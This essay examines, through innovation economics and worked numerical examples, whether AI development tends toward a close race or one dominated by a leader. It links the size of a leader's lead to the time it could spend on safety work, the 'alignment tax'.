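# Whether the payoffs to innovation make AI development a close race or one dominated by a leader

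## The question, and the economic terms it needs

In an AI race, developers compete to be first with more advanced artificial intelligence. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train large models, sell access to them and start work on the next ones. The firm with the best technology at a given moment is the leader, and any firm behind it that is still trying to catch up is a follower. In a close race, or neck-and-neck race, the top firms are level or nearly so, and one release can change the lead. In a leader-dominated race, one firm is so far ahead that a follower's next release would not overtake it.

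The difference matters for safety. A team can improve its chances of winning by relaxing its precautions, according to the *AI race* entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman have modeled this incentive formally. A firm with a long lead has less reason to relax its precautions, because it can stop to test and repair a system and still come out first.

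On 2 September 2023 Tanae, a user of the EA Forum, asked there, "Is AI like disk drives?" Makers of computer disk drives competed to store the most data in a given space, and a firm that built the densest drive yet could take a large share of the market from its competitors. Every firm had a reason to try, but trailing firms had a stronger one. A leader that brought out a better drive mostly kept the customers it already had, while a trailing firm that brought out the same drive could take customers from the leader and from other trailing firms. On this reasoning most innovation should come from trailing firms, and Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, did find that disk-drive firms trailing the leader innovated more. If AI is similar, Tanae argued, one should lean towards expecting a neck-and-neck race, and away from a world in which one firm is far ahead and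 able to pay an "alignment tax", meaning the extra time and money needed to make a system safe. Tanae asked mostly out of curiosity, and left open whether this might apply to chips, language models or something else in the industry.

The one reply came from someone who had done some modelling of such races and thought it hard to predict how any particular race would end. Some evidence suggests that the winner of a patent race innovates more afterwards. Other work, including models fitted to data, suggests that laggards often innovate more than leaders, but in the models, laggards that are far behind tend to give up. The replier tentatively concluded that a race with a small gap is roughly like a neck-and-neck race, that a larger gap gives the leader something like a monopoly, and that the cutoff between them is hard to place.

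The reply cites no particular study and gives no figures, so it settles little by itself. But it accounts for how far behind a follower is, which the disk-drive argument leaves out. A follower that would need three good releases in a row to win may not try, even if it has more to gain from winning than anyone else.

### What a better model earns

In an example with invented figures, two firms, A and B, sell access to language models. Customers pay by the token, a chunk of text about the length of a short word. Each year they buy a total of one billion batches, each containing a million tokens. A batch sells for $6 and costs the seller $2 in computing. The remaining $4 is the margin. A is the leader with 70% of sales, and B is the follower with 30%.

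Each firm's yearly profit, before research spending, is its share of sales times total sales times the margin. A earns 0.7 × 1 billion × $4, or $2.8 billion, and B earns $1.2 billion, so their joint profit is $4 billion. The shares are of tokens rather than customers, because one customer can use several suppliers' models at the same time, which economists call multihoming.

Now B releases the best model on the market, and the two firms trade places. B's profit rises from $1.2 billion to $2.8 billion a year, and the entire $1.6 billion gain comes from customers who used to buy from A. Economists call the part of an innovator's gain that comes from rivals' customers business stealing, though the term doesn't imply wrongdoing. In a growing market, some of the gain would come from new customers.

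Suppose A had released the better model instead, and its share had gone from 70% to 80%. A's profit would have risen by only $0.4 billion, since most of the new model's sales would have replaced sales of A's old one. This is the replacement effect, in which a firm has less incentive to innovate when its new product partly replaces profits it already earns. *Competition and Innovation* (Shapiro 2012) traces the idea to the economist Kenneth Arrow, who argued in 1962 that a monopolist has less reason to innovate than a competitive firm, because the monopolist already profits from the status quo.

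So B stands to gain four times as much as A, which illustrates Tanae's argument. The payoff to innovation is the profit a firm earns with a better product minus what it would earn without it. But the ratio assumes that A would keep its 70% if it did nothing. Alternatively, each firm might expect its rival to release the better model if it does not.

| What happens if the firm does not innovate | Payoff to A, the leader | Payoff to B, the follower |
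|---|---|---|
| The rival also stands still | $3.2bn − $2.8bn = $0.4bn | $2.8bn − $1.2bn = $1.6bn |
| The rival releases the better model | $3.2bn − $1.2bn = $2.0bn | $2.8bn − $0.8bn = $2.0bn |

In the second row, the follower no longer has an advantage. A has little to gain but could lose $1.6 billion, and avoiding that loss is worth as much to A as winning $1.6 billion is to B. The two amounts are equal because of the assumption that joint profit stays at $4 billion whoever is ahead, so one firm's gain is the other's loss. If joint profit were higher with A ahead, A would have the stronger incentive.

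Shapiro, a Berkeley economist writing about merger policy, combines both motives in one principle: firms innovate for the prospect of "gaining or protecting profitable sales" by offering customers more. He adds two conditions that reduce the payoff. First, market shares may be sticky, because customers are loyal to a brand or find it costly to switch. If B's superior model moved only 10 points of share, its payoff would be $0.4 billion instead of $1.6 billion, and A would have correspondingly less to defend. Second, imitation may be fast. If A could copy B's advance and win its customers back after three months, B would again collect about $0.4 billion. The imitation rate is how fast a follower catches up by copying or learning from the leader, as opposed to doing its own research. A high rate keeps the firms close together but also gives each of them less reason to get ahead.

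### Competing on price and competing on quantity

The $4 margin in the example was an assumption. In a real market, the margin depends on how the firms compete, which economists describe with two standard models.

In the Bertrand model, which Joseph Bertrand proposed in 1883, firms set prices and customers choose among them. Suppose A's and B's AI models are equally good and customers care only about price. If both firms charge $6, A can cut its price to $5.90 and take every customer. B then has reason to charge $5.80, and the cuts continue until both charge $2, the cost of the computing, and earn no profit. The cuts stop there because a firm that raised its price would lose all its customers, and one that lowered it would lose money on every sale. This is an equilibrium, a situation in which no firm can do better by changing its own choice while the others keep to theirs.

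A lead changes the result. Suppose customers think A's model is worth $3 more per batch than B's. B cannot charge less than $2 without losing money, so A can charge just under $5, keep every customer and earn close to $3 billion a year. B earns nothing, and it has to overtake A to earn anything, because if it only drew level, the price would fall to $2 for both.

In Antoine Augustin Cournot's older model, from 1838, each firm decides how much to sell, for instance by deciding how much computing capacity to set up, and the price settles where buyers will take the total. Suppose again that the two AI models are equally good. Each firm sells half a billion batches at $6, and every extra 100 million batches lowers the price by 80 cents. If A sells 100 million more, the price drops to $5.20 and A's profit falls from $2 billion to $1.92 billion. If A sells 100 million fewer, the price rises to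 $6.80 and its profit is again $1.92 billion. Neither firm gains by selling more or less, so this too is an equilibrium, but here equally matched firms earn $2 billion each, so a follower makes a profit even if it only catches up.

AI firms seem to compete in both ways. They can change a posted price overnight, which is close to Bertrand's model, but they have to plan data centres well in advance, which is closer to Cournot's. Which model fits better matters because it affects how much being level with a rival hurts a firm's profits, and so how hard the firm will work to avoid it.

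### From a lead to time for safety

Lead time is the number of months a follower needs to reach the leader's present capability. It links this question to the alignment tax, which markovial and Dakara define as the extra cost of ensuring that an AI system is aligned (does what its developers intend), relative to an unaligned alternative. They warn that the word "tax" can mislead, since the cost can be extra developer time, extra computing or lower performance as well as money. At one extreme there is no tax, and nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system because the aligned one performs just as well. At the other, the system loses all of its performance when it is aligned.

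In the example, suppose A has a new model ready, B is six months from matching it, and making the model safe takes four months. A can do the work and still release two months before B. With a lead time of one month, the same work would put A three months behind B. If the firms traded places for those three months, A would lose about $400 million. A tax in lost performance has a similar effect. If safety training made a firm's model worth $1 less per batch to customers, then under price competition a leader with a $3 advantage would keep $2 of it, while a firm level with its rival would lose every customer.

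A close race always leaves firms little time for safety research, but it leaves them without the money for it only if competition has reduced their profit margins. Evenly matched firms in a Cournot market could afford a good deal of safety research, though they might not risk waiting for the results.

EA Forum's *Alignment tax* reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes between finding ways to pay the tax, for instance by persuading developers or helping them to coordinate, and doing research to reduce it. If the tax were small enough, a developer with almost any lead could pay it without falling behind.

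### Why the answer is not obvious

In the table above, the customers a follower hopes to take are the same ones the leader fears losing, so one set of payoffs can push the follower to attack and the leader to defend. Economists have disagreed about which incentive is stronger. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued in 1982 that a monopolist has the greater incentive to patent a new technology, and will patent it first to keep a competitor out. Reinganum, in *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly*, replied that when the outcome of research is uncertain, the incumbent invests less than the challenger.

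A firm's incentive to innovate also differs from its ability to do so. Shapiro discusses Arrow's view alongside that of Joseph Schumpeter, who credited much of economic progress to large firms. New firms often disrupt markets, and they are freer to do so because they have no existing customers to protect. Yet larger firms are often nearer the cutting edge, and they can spread the cost of an improvement over more sales. An AI leader might therefore have less incentive than its follower to build the next model, but still build it first.

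Even if followers try harder than the leader at one moment, the race may not stay close over a long series of releases, because a follower that wins becomes the leader and takes on the leader's incentives. Economists call the pattern action-reaction if the current follower tends to win the next innovation, so that the lead keeps changing hands, and increasing dominance if the current leader tends to win it, so that the gap can grow with every release.

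Shapiro quotes Gilbert to the effect that economics has many models of competition and innovation, and that the important thing is to know which of them suits a given market. For AI that means working through the matter in roughly this order:

1. Compare the incentives of leader and follower to build the next model, stating the comparison case.
2. Follow those incentives over many releases, as the firms change places or fail to.
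3. Allow for distance, which may make followers give up, and for imitation, which may bring them back.
4. Check the theory against what happened in older industries.
5. Fill in AI's own numbers for shares, margins and the customers who move after a release.
6. Measure the present gap between the leading firms.
7. Convert that gap into months that a leader could spend on safety.

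## What a better model is worth to the leader and to a follower

Whether a better AI model is worth more to the leader or to a follower depends on what each firm expects to happen if it does nothing. Economists debated this question for two decades, mostly by comparing a monopolist with a new firm trying to enter its market. Their arguments apply to AI because a monopolist is a leader with every customer and an entrant is a follower with none, but they need some adjustment for the profits that AI followers already earn.

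### A leader that nobody threatens

In 1962, Kenneth Arrow compared a monopolist with a firm in a competitive industry, either of which might invent a cheaper way of making the same product. Gilbert (2006) explains in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* that Arrow assumed the inventor would have a perfect and permanent right to the invention. Arrow also assumed that nobody could compete with the monopolist, even by inventing something.

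Suppose the monopolist earns $50 million a year with the old process and would earn $80 million with the new one, a gain of $30 million. A firm in the competitive industry earns no profit because competition has pushed the price down to cost, so it would gain the full $80 million if the invention let it take over the market. The replacement effect is the $50 million difference between the two gains, which equals what the monopolist was already earning.

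Economists call an innovation drastic if the winner can charge the full monopoly price despite competition from the old technology. After a smaller improvement, the winner must price low enough to keep out firms that still use the old process. Arrow showed that in this case too, a monopolist gains less from the innovation than a competitive firm would, as long as the competitive firm was earning no profit before.

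Arrow's ranking can flip when the innovation is a new product. An AI leader can keep its old model on sale at a low price and charge more for the new one. Gilbert describes a model by Greenstein and Ramey in which a monopolist uses two products to separate customers by what they will pay, and so earns more from the new product than a newcomer selling only that product. In one model in *Product Innovation Incentives*, a monopolist selling both products has more to gain than a newcomer competing against the old product if and only if the new product is better. According to Gilbert, Arrow's result is most likely to hold where firms already compete hard in the old product and the new one makes it obsolete.

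### A leader that could lose its place

In 1982 Richard Gilbert, who later wrote that survey, and David Newbery dropped the assumption that the monopolist is protected from entry. In their model, a monopolist and an entrant bid for the patent on a new technology. The bids represent research spending, and the higher bidder gets the patent. The entrant can enter the market only by winning.

Suppose a monopolist earns $36 million and two equal firms would earn $16 million each, as in Cournot's model with a simple demand curve. An entrant would bid up to $16 million for a new technology that is no better than the old one. The monopolist would bid up to $20 million, because winning keeps its profit at $36 million instead of letting it fall to $16 million. So the monopolist wins and stays a monopolist, and it may never use the technology it bought.

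The leader is willing to pay $4 million more than the follower because competition would reduce total industry profit by that amount, to $32 million. Because of this efficiency effect, a leader has the stronger incentive to innovate when total industry profit is higher if it stays ahead than if it is overtaken.

The result holds only if the highest bidder is nearly certain to get the patent and there is no other way into the market. In AI, a follower can probably reach a similar capability by more than one route. *Patent Races and Market Structure*, an Oxford doctoral thesis (Vickers, 1985), considers the case where there are several patents and the entrant needs only one of them. With two patents, the monopolist in the example would have to outbid the entrant twice, at $16 million each time. It lets the entrant in, because it would otherwise be paying $32 million to protect $20 million.

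Vickers also looked at markets with several existing firms. If two firms earn $16 million each and a third would bring all of them down to $9 million, then each of the two would pay up to $7 million to keep the newcomer out, and the newcomer would pay up to $9 million to get in. Together the two would lose $14 million, so they could jointly outbid the newcomer, but each would rather the other paid. For a large improvement, an existing firm will instead bid more than the newcomer, because it also wants an advantage over the other existing firms. AI has several firms near the top, so if a leader defended its position against a newcomer, part of the benefit would go to its other rivals.

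### A leader that would rather wait

In Reinganum's 1983 model, unlike in an auction, no firm can be sure of winning. Spending more on research raises a firm's chance of success at each moment, but its rival may still succeed first. The innovation is drastic, so the winner takes the market and the loser gets nothing. Until one firm succeeds, the incumbent keeps earning its existing profits.

Each firm raises its research effort until the last bit of effort costs as much as it is expected to bring in. Success replaces the firm's present position with the prize, so the condition for each firm is:

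marginal cost of research = value of the prize − value of the firm's present position

The prize is the same for both, but the incumbent's present position is worth more because it includes the old profits. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and, while the race is undecided, the incumbent's position is worth 43 and the challenger's 20. Raising the chance of succeeding now by one percentage point is then worth 0.57 to the incumbent and 0.80 to the challenger. The challenger therefore does more research and is more likely than not to win. Vickers notes that the proof extends to several equal challengers, so with three of them the incumbent's chance of winning is below one in four.

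Either firm would earn the same profit by winning here, so there is no efficiency effect. A smaller innovation does create one, because the incumbent keeps more profit by winning than the challenger could earn, and the two effects then work in opposite directions. Reinganum showed that the challenger still invests more for some non-drastic innovations. But Gilbert says it isn't hard to construct examples in which the incumbent invests at more than twice the challenger's rate when the old technology remains a close substitute for the new one.

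### The dispute in the *American Economic Review*

Both papers appeared in the *American Economic Review*, where the argument continued in 1984. Reinganum had concluded that, for sufficiently radical innovations, the assumption about uncertainty explained why her result differed from Gilbert and Newbery's. In their reply, Gilbert and Newbery gave an example with no uncertainty about research in which the firms choose at the same time and the challenger is still more likely to win. Vickers, who reviewed the exchange a year later, thought Reinganum's conclusion was overstated because the models also differ in who moves first. Gilbert and Newbery's auction, in which only the winner pays, has the same outcome as a race in which the incumbent commits its research budget first, whereas Reinganum's firms choose at the same time.

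They thought it natural for the incumbent to go first, since it is already there. Reinganum answered that the entrant could equally well go first, because the incumbent may not know the entrant exists until it starts investing. Vickers pointed out that going first is a handicap if firms can't recover their research spending. A challenger that had to go first would bid nothing, knowing that the incumbent would top any bid it could afford, and the incumbent would then win for almost nothing. He decided that no order of moves was satisfactory if each firm makes only one decision for the whole race. But he accepted that Reinganum had found a real reason for an incumbent to invest less, which is that it wants its present profits to last.

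Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, raised a different objection, that an entrant that wins the patent can sell or license it to the monopolist. If such deals cost nothing to arrange, some firm will earn the monopoly profit whoever wins the patent, and the firm that is better at research will do the research. Vickers replied that competition authorities would be very unlikely to allow a license that created a monopoly. They would probably also block a similar deal between the two leading AI firms.

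Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what the incumbent expects if it fails to innovate. Arrow's monopolist keeps its old profits indefinitely, while Gilbert and Newbery's is certain to lose its monopoly. Reinganum's incumbent keeps its old profits until a challenger succeeds, but doesn't know when that will be.

### The joint-profit rule

The comparison is simple for two firms if exactly one of them will get the better product. The leader's stake is its profit if it wins, less its profit if the follower wins. The follower's stake is its profit if it wins, less its profit if the leader wins. So the follower is keener when:

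follower's profit if it wins − follower's profit if it loses > leader's profit if it wins − leader's profit if it loses

Adding both firms' losing profits to each side gives:

follower's profit if it wins + leader's profit if it loses > leader's profit if it wins + follower's profit if it loses

The follower has a larger stake in winning than the leader exactly when the two firms' joint profit would be higher after the follower wins than after the leader wins. The difference between their stakes equals the difference in joint profit. Gilbert and Newbery's auction is the case in which a losing follower earns nothing and a winning leader has a monopoly.

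The rule doesn't include today's profits. If the leader is going to lose those profits anyway, they can't weaken its incentive to innovate, however large they are.

In the two cases below, the leader earns 60 today and the follower earns 20. The figures are invented, and the unit could be millions of dollars a month.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| If the leader wins: leader / follower | 80 / 10 | 95 / 0 |
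| If the follower wins: leader / follower | 35 / 65 | 5 / 60 |
| Joint profit if the leader wins | 90 | 95 |
| Joint profit if the follower wins | 100 | 65 |
| Stake against being overtaken or left behind: leader / follower | 45 / 55 | 90 / 60 |
| Stake against standing still: leader / follower | 20 / 45 | 35 / 40 |

In Case A, the leader still earns a decent profit after the follower overtakes it, perhaps because the two models suit different customers. Joint profit is 10 higher if the follower wins, and the follower's stake is 10 higher than the leader's. In Case B, if the leader wins, the follower's profit falls to zero and the leader can charge much more. If the follower wins, the two firms are close enough to undercut each other, and joint profit falls to 65. The leader's stake is 30 higher than the follower's.

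### What makes joint profit higher one way or the other

Vickers worked this out for two firms with different production costs. Suppose that nobody will pay more than $30 above the leader's present unit cost, that each extra unit sold lowers the price by $1, and that the follower's unit cost is $3 higher than the leader's. A new technology would bring the winner's unit cost to $3 below the leader's present level. If the firms compete on quantity, as in Cournot's model, the leader earns $169 and the follower $49 if the leader wins, while the leader earns $81 and the follower $144 if the follower wins. Winning rather than losing is therefore worth $95 to the follower and $88 to the leader. The follower gains slightly more because the firms' joint profit is $225 when it wins and $218 when the leader does.

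If the follower starts $9 behind instead of $3, joint profit after the follower wins is still $225, because the new technology replaces its old one. But joint profit after the leader wins rises to $234, since the leader now faces a much weaker rival and earns $225 of that by itself. Winning is now worth more to the leader ($144) than to the follower ($135). With this kind of competition, a follower has the greater incentive only if the current gap and the improvement are both fairly small.

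Vickers found that under price competition the leader always has the larger stake, unless the innovation is drastic, in which case the stakes are equal. The earlier example shows why. A billion batches are sold a year, and the leader's model is worth $3 more per batch than the follower's. Suppose the next model will be worth another $3. If the leader releases it, its model is $6 better than the alternative and it can earn nearly $6 billion. If the follower releases it, its model is only $3 better than the leader's old one, so it earns nearly $3 billion. The loser earns nothing in either case, so these amounts are also the two firms' stakes. Even compared with neither firm releasing the model, the follower has no more to gain than the leader, because either firm would add $3 billion to what it earns today.

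Gilbert reports a similar pattern in work by the economist Jan Boone. The most efficient firm values a new technology more than its rivals do if competition is aggressive, but the least efficient firm values it most if competition is weak. Gilbert adds that firms probably compete harder when their costs and quality are similar. If so, the efficiency effect should be strongest where a follower's win would leave the two firms almost level, because prices would then fall furthest.

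### What becomes of the disk-drive argument

The forum argument about disk drives compares innovating with standing still. On that comparison, the follower has the stronger incentive to innovate in both cases in the table. If the alternative to innovating is being overtaken, the follower still has the stronger incentive in Case A, by a smaller margin, but not in Case B.

Business stealing is large in Case B, where the leader's profit falls from 60 to 5 when the follower overtakes it. But the leader would pay up to 90 to avoid being overtaken, while the follower would pay only 60 to overtake. So besides showing that a better AI model takes a lot of customers from rivals, one has to know whether the two firms together would earn more or less afterwards.

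The forum argument is partly right about the other trailing firms. With more than two firms, the rule still applies to any two of them, and whatever the follower takes from a third firm adds to its joint profit with the leader. A follower that would win customers mainly from other followers could be keener than the leader even if it took little business from the leader. But the leader may be able to win those same customers, so what matters is how much more the follower would take from other firms than the leader would.

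Reinganum's result also gives the argument some support, though in her model the prize is equally large for both firms. The challenger tries harder because it has no current profits that success would end, not because it has more customers to take. The result is firmest for an AI model so good that customers abandon the old ones completely, and is much less informative about a modest upgrade. The replacement effect can be large in practice. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2013) estimated that in disk drives it explained at least 51% of established firms' delay in innovating relative to entrants, even though the established firms had strong motives to preempt rivals.

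### Telling which comparison fits

A firm rarely knows for certain whether its rival will stand still. Let q be the chance that the rival releases the better model if the firm itself does not. The payoff to innovating is then the stake against standing still, plus q times what the firm would lose from today's profit if the rival got ahead. In the two cases this gives:

- Case A: 20 + 25q for the leader and 45 + 10q for the follower.
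- Case B: 35 + 55q for the leader and 40 + 20q for the follower.

If both firms face the same chance q that their rival will release a better model, the follower has the larger stake in Case A for any q. In Case B, the leader has the larger stake once q exceeds one in seven, or about 14%, so a fairly small threat can reverse the ranking. But the two firms may well face different chances. If the follower is certain that the leader will release a better model, the follower's stake in Case B is 60, and the leader's stake exceeds that only if the leader thinks the follower has more than a 45% chance of releasing one.

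To estimate the leader's q, an analyst would look for a rival model that is already in training or testing, is likely to beat the leader's current model, and would be released before the leader's model has earned most of its money. Standing still is a reasonable approximation for the leader if there is no such rival, or if market shares are sticky. Shapiro describes Arrow's monopolist as a firm that "will make substantial sales even if it does not innovate". If this would be true of the AI leader over the next year, the leader stands to lose little, even to a follower that is sure to overtake it.

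Whether Arrow's analysis or Gilbert and Newbery's better describes the leader's choice can change within a few months. Arrow's fits better just after the leader's release, when followers have nothing comparable nearly ready. As a follower's next release gets closer, Gilbert and Newbery's becomes a better fit, and the leader has more reason to hurry.

Whinston (2012), in *Comment on "Competition and Innovation"*, points out that competition that lowers a firm's profits today gives it more reason to innovate, while competition expected to lower its profits after the innovation gives it less. Low margins during a price war between AI firms are therefore a sign of a strong incentive to innovate only if a better model would let the winner escape the price war.

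AI releases also differ from patents, because a patent shuts the loser out, while a leader's new model does not stop a follower from releasing an equally good one a month later. If the rival is going to release its model anyway, a firm can only choose between falling behind and drawing level. Suppose that in Case B two level firms would earn 25 each. The leader's stake is then 20, because it would earn 25 instead of 5, and the follower's is 25, because it would earn 25 instead of nothing. The follower's stake is again slightly larger, but both are far below the 90 and 60 in the table, which apply only while one firm has the better model to itself.

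## Whether the same firm keeps winning over a series of releases

The stakes in a single release can't show whether an AI race will still be close ten releases later, because the firms may change places. Some economic models produce action-reaction, in which the lead keeps changing hands, while others produce increasing dominance, in which the gap grows. Their results differ mostly because of a few assumptions about the market.

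### A series of auctions

Vickers took up this question in the last chapter of his 1985 thesis and again in an article, Vickers (1986), *The Evolution of Market Structure When There Is a Sequence of Innovations*. The model in the thesis has two firms and a fixed number of periods. Each period runs as follows:

1. The firms bid for a new technology with a lower production cost than either firm has now. The higher bidder gets it and pays the most that the other firm would have paid.
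2. The winner becomes the low-cost firm, even if it was behind before. The loser keeps its old technology.
3. Both firms sell to customers, and their profits depend on the two technologies they now hold.

Then the next auction begins, and the firms again consider the profits and bids of all later periods when they bid. Vickers solved the model backwards, starting with the last auction. The follower wins that auction if the firms' joint profit would be higher with the follower ahead, as with a single innovation. In earlier auctions, the same rule applies to the firms' joint payoff over all the remaining periods, minus what they will spend on bids.

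His condition for action-reaction is that the two firms together earn more in a period when the loser is one step behind the winner than when it is two or more steps behind. If this holds at every stage, the follower wins every auction. To see why, suppose the follower will win all the later auctions. Whoever wins today will then lose tomorrow, and after tomorrow's auction the two firms will have the same pair of costs whichever of them won today. Today's result therefore affects their joint payoff in only two ways, and both favor the follower. If the follower wins, joint profit this period is higher because the firms are closer together. Tomorrow's technology will also be cheaper to buy, because a leader gains less from beating a close rival than a distant one and so bids less.

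Vickers also found that the leader wins every auction if a firm earns nothing while it is behind. The firms' joint profit is then the leader's profit, which rises as its rival falls further behind.

These two results leave a gap because the leader won't necessarily win every time, even if the firms earn more together when far apart. A follower that is far behind earns little by staying there, so it bids more for the next technology, and the leader has to pay more to keep it behind. If the follower earns nothing from any position behind the leader, this extra cost disappears.

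### One market under two kinds of competition

Suppose customers will pay at most $100 for a unit of some product, and each extra unit sold lowers the price by $1, so that P = 100 − Q. A new technology will let its owner produce at a unit cost of $40. If the firms compete on quantity, as in Cournot's model, each firm's profit is

((100 − 2 × own cost + rival's cost) / 3)²

The table gives the results for two starting positions, rounded to the nearest dollar.

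| | Leader at $45, follower at $50 | Leader at $50, follower at $60 |
|---|---|---|
| Profits if the leader wins: leader / follower | 544 / 178 | 711 / 44 |
| Profits if the follower wins: leader / follower | 278 / 469 | 178 / 544 |
| Joint profit if the leader wins | 722 | 756 |
| Joint profit if the follower wins | 747 | 722 |
| Stake in winning: leader / follower | 267 / 292 | 533 / 500 |

The follower is keener in the first case and the leader in the second. To find the cutoff, let g be the difference between the loser's cost and the new cost of $40. The winner earns ((60 + g)/3)² and the loser earns ((60 − 2g)/3)², which add up to

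800 − (5/9) × g × (24 − g)

Joint profit is 800 when the firms are level, falls to 720 when the loser is $12 behind, and returns to 800 when it is $24 behind. Profit falls at first mainly because an inefficient firm makes some of the output. It recovers as the gap widens because the inefficient firm sells so little that the winner nearly has a monopoly.

If the leader wins, g is the follower's present distance from the new technology, and if the follower wins, g is the leader's. The curve is symmetric around $12, so joint profit is higher after a follower's win exactly when the two distances add up to less than $24. They add up to $15 in the first case ($5 and $10) and $30 in the second ($10 and $20). This rule applies as long as the loser still sells something, which it does here if it is less than $30 behind.

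Suppose a second technology, with a cost of $35, will follow the first. If the firms start with costs of $45 and $50, the follower wins both auctions. The prospect of a second auction also widens the difference between the firms' stakes in the first, raising the leader's stake from 267 to 347 and the follower's from 292 to 458. Most of the change comes from the price of the second technology, which is 289 if the follower wins the first auction and 375 if the leader does.

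If two firms start with unit costs of $50 and $60, and technologies with unit costs of $40 and then $30 are auctioned, the leader wins both auctions. In the first, the leader's stake is 844 and the follower's is 778. The leader's advantage would be larger without the effect that stopped Vickers from simply reversing his condition. After winning the first auction, the leader has to pay 700 in the second to hold off a rival at $60, whereas the follower, had it won the first, would have to pay only 611 to hold off a rival at $50.

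Under price competition, as in Bertrand's model, the lower-cost firm charges just under its rival's cost and makes all the sales. In the first case, with the firms' costs at $45 and $50, a leader that wins the $40 technology charges $50, sells 50 units and earns $500. A follower that wins it can charge only $45, because the old leader could undercut anything higher, so it sells 55 units and earns $275. The loser earns nothing, so winning is worth $500 to the leader and $275 to the follower. The leader therefore outbids the follower in this auction and again in the next, and the cost gap grows from $5 to $10 and then $15. Under quantity competition, the same two technologies would have left a gap of $5 after each auction, with the lead switching firms each time.

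### Fiercer competition and a wider gap

Economists usually regard price competition as fiercer than quantity competition, because it gives customers lower prices at any given costs. But in the example it also leads to one firm pulling ahead. The leader's cost falls from $45 to $35, yet its customers still pay $50 because the follower's cost hasn't changed. Under quantity competition the price starts higher, at $65, but falls by $3.33 with each release. If the lead kept alternating and costs kept falling by $5 per release, the price would drop below $50 at the fifth release.

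Vickers explained this by how much a firm loses when a rival overtakes it. Under quantity competition, the overtaken firm still makes money and may soon regain the lead, partly because its rival isn't strongly motivated to stop it. A leader will pay a lot to avoid being overtaken under price competition, because its profit would drop to zero.

In the price-competition example, the leader wins both auctions but spends about two-thirds of its profits keeping the follower out. It earns 1,250 over the two periods and spends 825 on its bids, which is what the follower would have earned by winning both auctions. The follower pays nothing. An AI firm that stayed ahead in this way could have a wide technical lead and still have little money to spare.

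Vickers didn't model the product market inside the sequence of auctions. He only assumed that profits had certain properties, and he asked readers to treat his remarks about the two kinds of competition as "conjectures to be explored further, rather than as conclusions".

Later work justified that caution by weakening the link between price competition and increasing dominance. In *Sequential Product Innovation and Industry Evolution*, Beath, Katsoulacos and Ulph (1987) kept the auctions and the price competition but had innovations raise quality instead of lowering costs. They derived one condition under which the current leader loses its place and another under which it keeps it. It is more natural to treat innovations in AI models as improvements in quality, so price competition alone doesn't determine whether the same AI developer keeps winning.

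A second line of work drops the auction. In 1994 Michael Riordan and David Salant studied two price-setting firms that could each buy the latest production technology from an outside supplier. They found that only one firm ever invests. It discourages its rival by buying new technology so often that it uses up all its profit. In *The Dynamics of Bertrand Price Competition with Cost-Reducing Investments* (2015), Iskhakov, Rust and Schjerning showed that this outcome is guaranteed only if three assumptions hold together: technology improves on a known schedule, the firms take turns to invest, and the time between turns shrinks to zero. If any of the three fails, firms typically leapfrog each other even though they compete on price. There are usually many equilibria, and if the firms invest simultaneously, these still include one in which a single firm does all the investing.

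Here either firm can buy the new technology for the same fee, whereas in Vickers's price-competition result the loser is shut out of it. When the technology improves unexpectedly, the firm that was behind may buy it first.

Uncertainty about timing also helps challengers. Reinganum's *Innovation and Industry Evolution* extended her one-innovation model to a sequence in which each winner has a monopoly until someone makes the next innovation. Every challenger invests more than the incumbent, so a monopoly tends to be short. Vickers reworked this model with an endless series of equally profitable innovations and found that the incumbent does no research, because winning again would only bring the profit it already has. Adding challengers also reduces each one's incentive to win, because a new incumbent can expect to be replaced sooner. But firms in this model have either the whole market or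 none of it, so it leaves out a follower that still sells a second-best AI model.

### What the firms spend on effort

A firm deciding whether to fight for the next release also considers how expensive the following years will be. Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, replaced the auctions with two firms that continuously choose how hard to work, while chance also affects the gap between them. They found that the gap tends to move in the direction that raises the firms' joint payoff, which is their joint profit from sales minus their joint cost of effort. The gap could therefore tend to widen even if joint profit from sales were the same at every gap, as long as the firms spent less on research when they were further apart.

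Eric Rasmusen's *A Theory of Rivalry* (1989) isolates this effect in a model where two firms divide a fixed total prize each period, and each is ahead, level or behind. Both work hardest when they are level, because either could then move up or down. In the last period the leader and the follower make equal efforts, because the leader would lose exactly what the follower would gain. In every earlier period the leader works harder than the follower, because staying ahead both keeps its share and avoids the period of intense effort that would follow if the firms drew level. A follower that catches up gains a larger share but then has to go through that period.

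Rasmusen abandoned the paper because he thought too many similar ones were appearing. He also thought it useless just to find out who tries harder in a particular model, and wanted each model to illustrate one influence clearly. His model illustrates why being level can be unattractive to both firms. If two AI firms each spend more on training runs whenever they are level, the extra spending alone would tend to put one ahead.

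Using numerical simulations, Budd and colleagues also found that the direction of the race and how hard the firms work affect each other. There may be equilibria in which the follower works harder even though every other effect favors the leader. An analyst who knew all the profits and research costs in such a market could still get the direction wrong.

### Improvements that start from where each firm stands

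In Vickers's auctions, the leader and the follower would get the same new technology by winning, so the follower would improve more. Many real improvements instead build on what a firm already has, making its own product a little better or cheaper.

Suppose the firms in the market above have unit costs of $45 and $50, compete on quantity, and can each pay to lower their own cost by $1. The leader sells 20 units and the follower 15. The saving raises the leader's profit by about 27 and the follower's by about 20, so the leader has more reason to make the improvement. The follower had more reason to win the $40 technology, which would have cut its cost by $10 and the leader's by only $5. The market and the kind of competition are the same in both cases.

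Athey and Schmutzler (2001), in *Investment and market dominance*, turned this reasoning into general conditions. The leader invests more than the follower, which they call weak increasing dominance, if:

- a firm gains more from an improvement when its own position is better;
- it gains less when its rival's position is better;
- it gains less when its rival invests more;
- improvement doesn't cost the leader much more than it costs the follower.

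The first three usually occur together. A firm with a better product sells more units at a higher margin, so it can apply an improvement to more sales, while a strong rival takes some of those sales away. Athey and Schmutzler showed that this holds in several standard models of price and quantity competition, including those with differentiated goods and linear demand. Vickers's distinction between the two matters much less here.

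The conditions under which the leader invests more are most reliable for firms that look only at immediate profits or commit to long-term investment plans. When two firms revise their plans as they go, the leader still invests more under further restrictions on how profits respond. With three or more firms, a firm may also invest to change what a third firm does later, and if the firms are patient enough, this can mean the leader no longer invests more.

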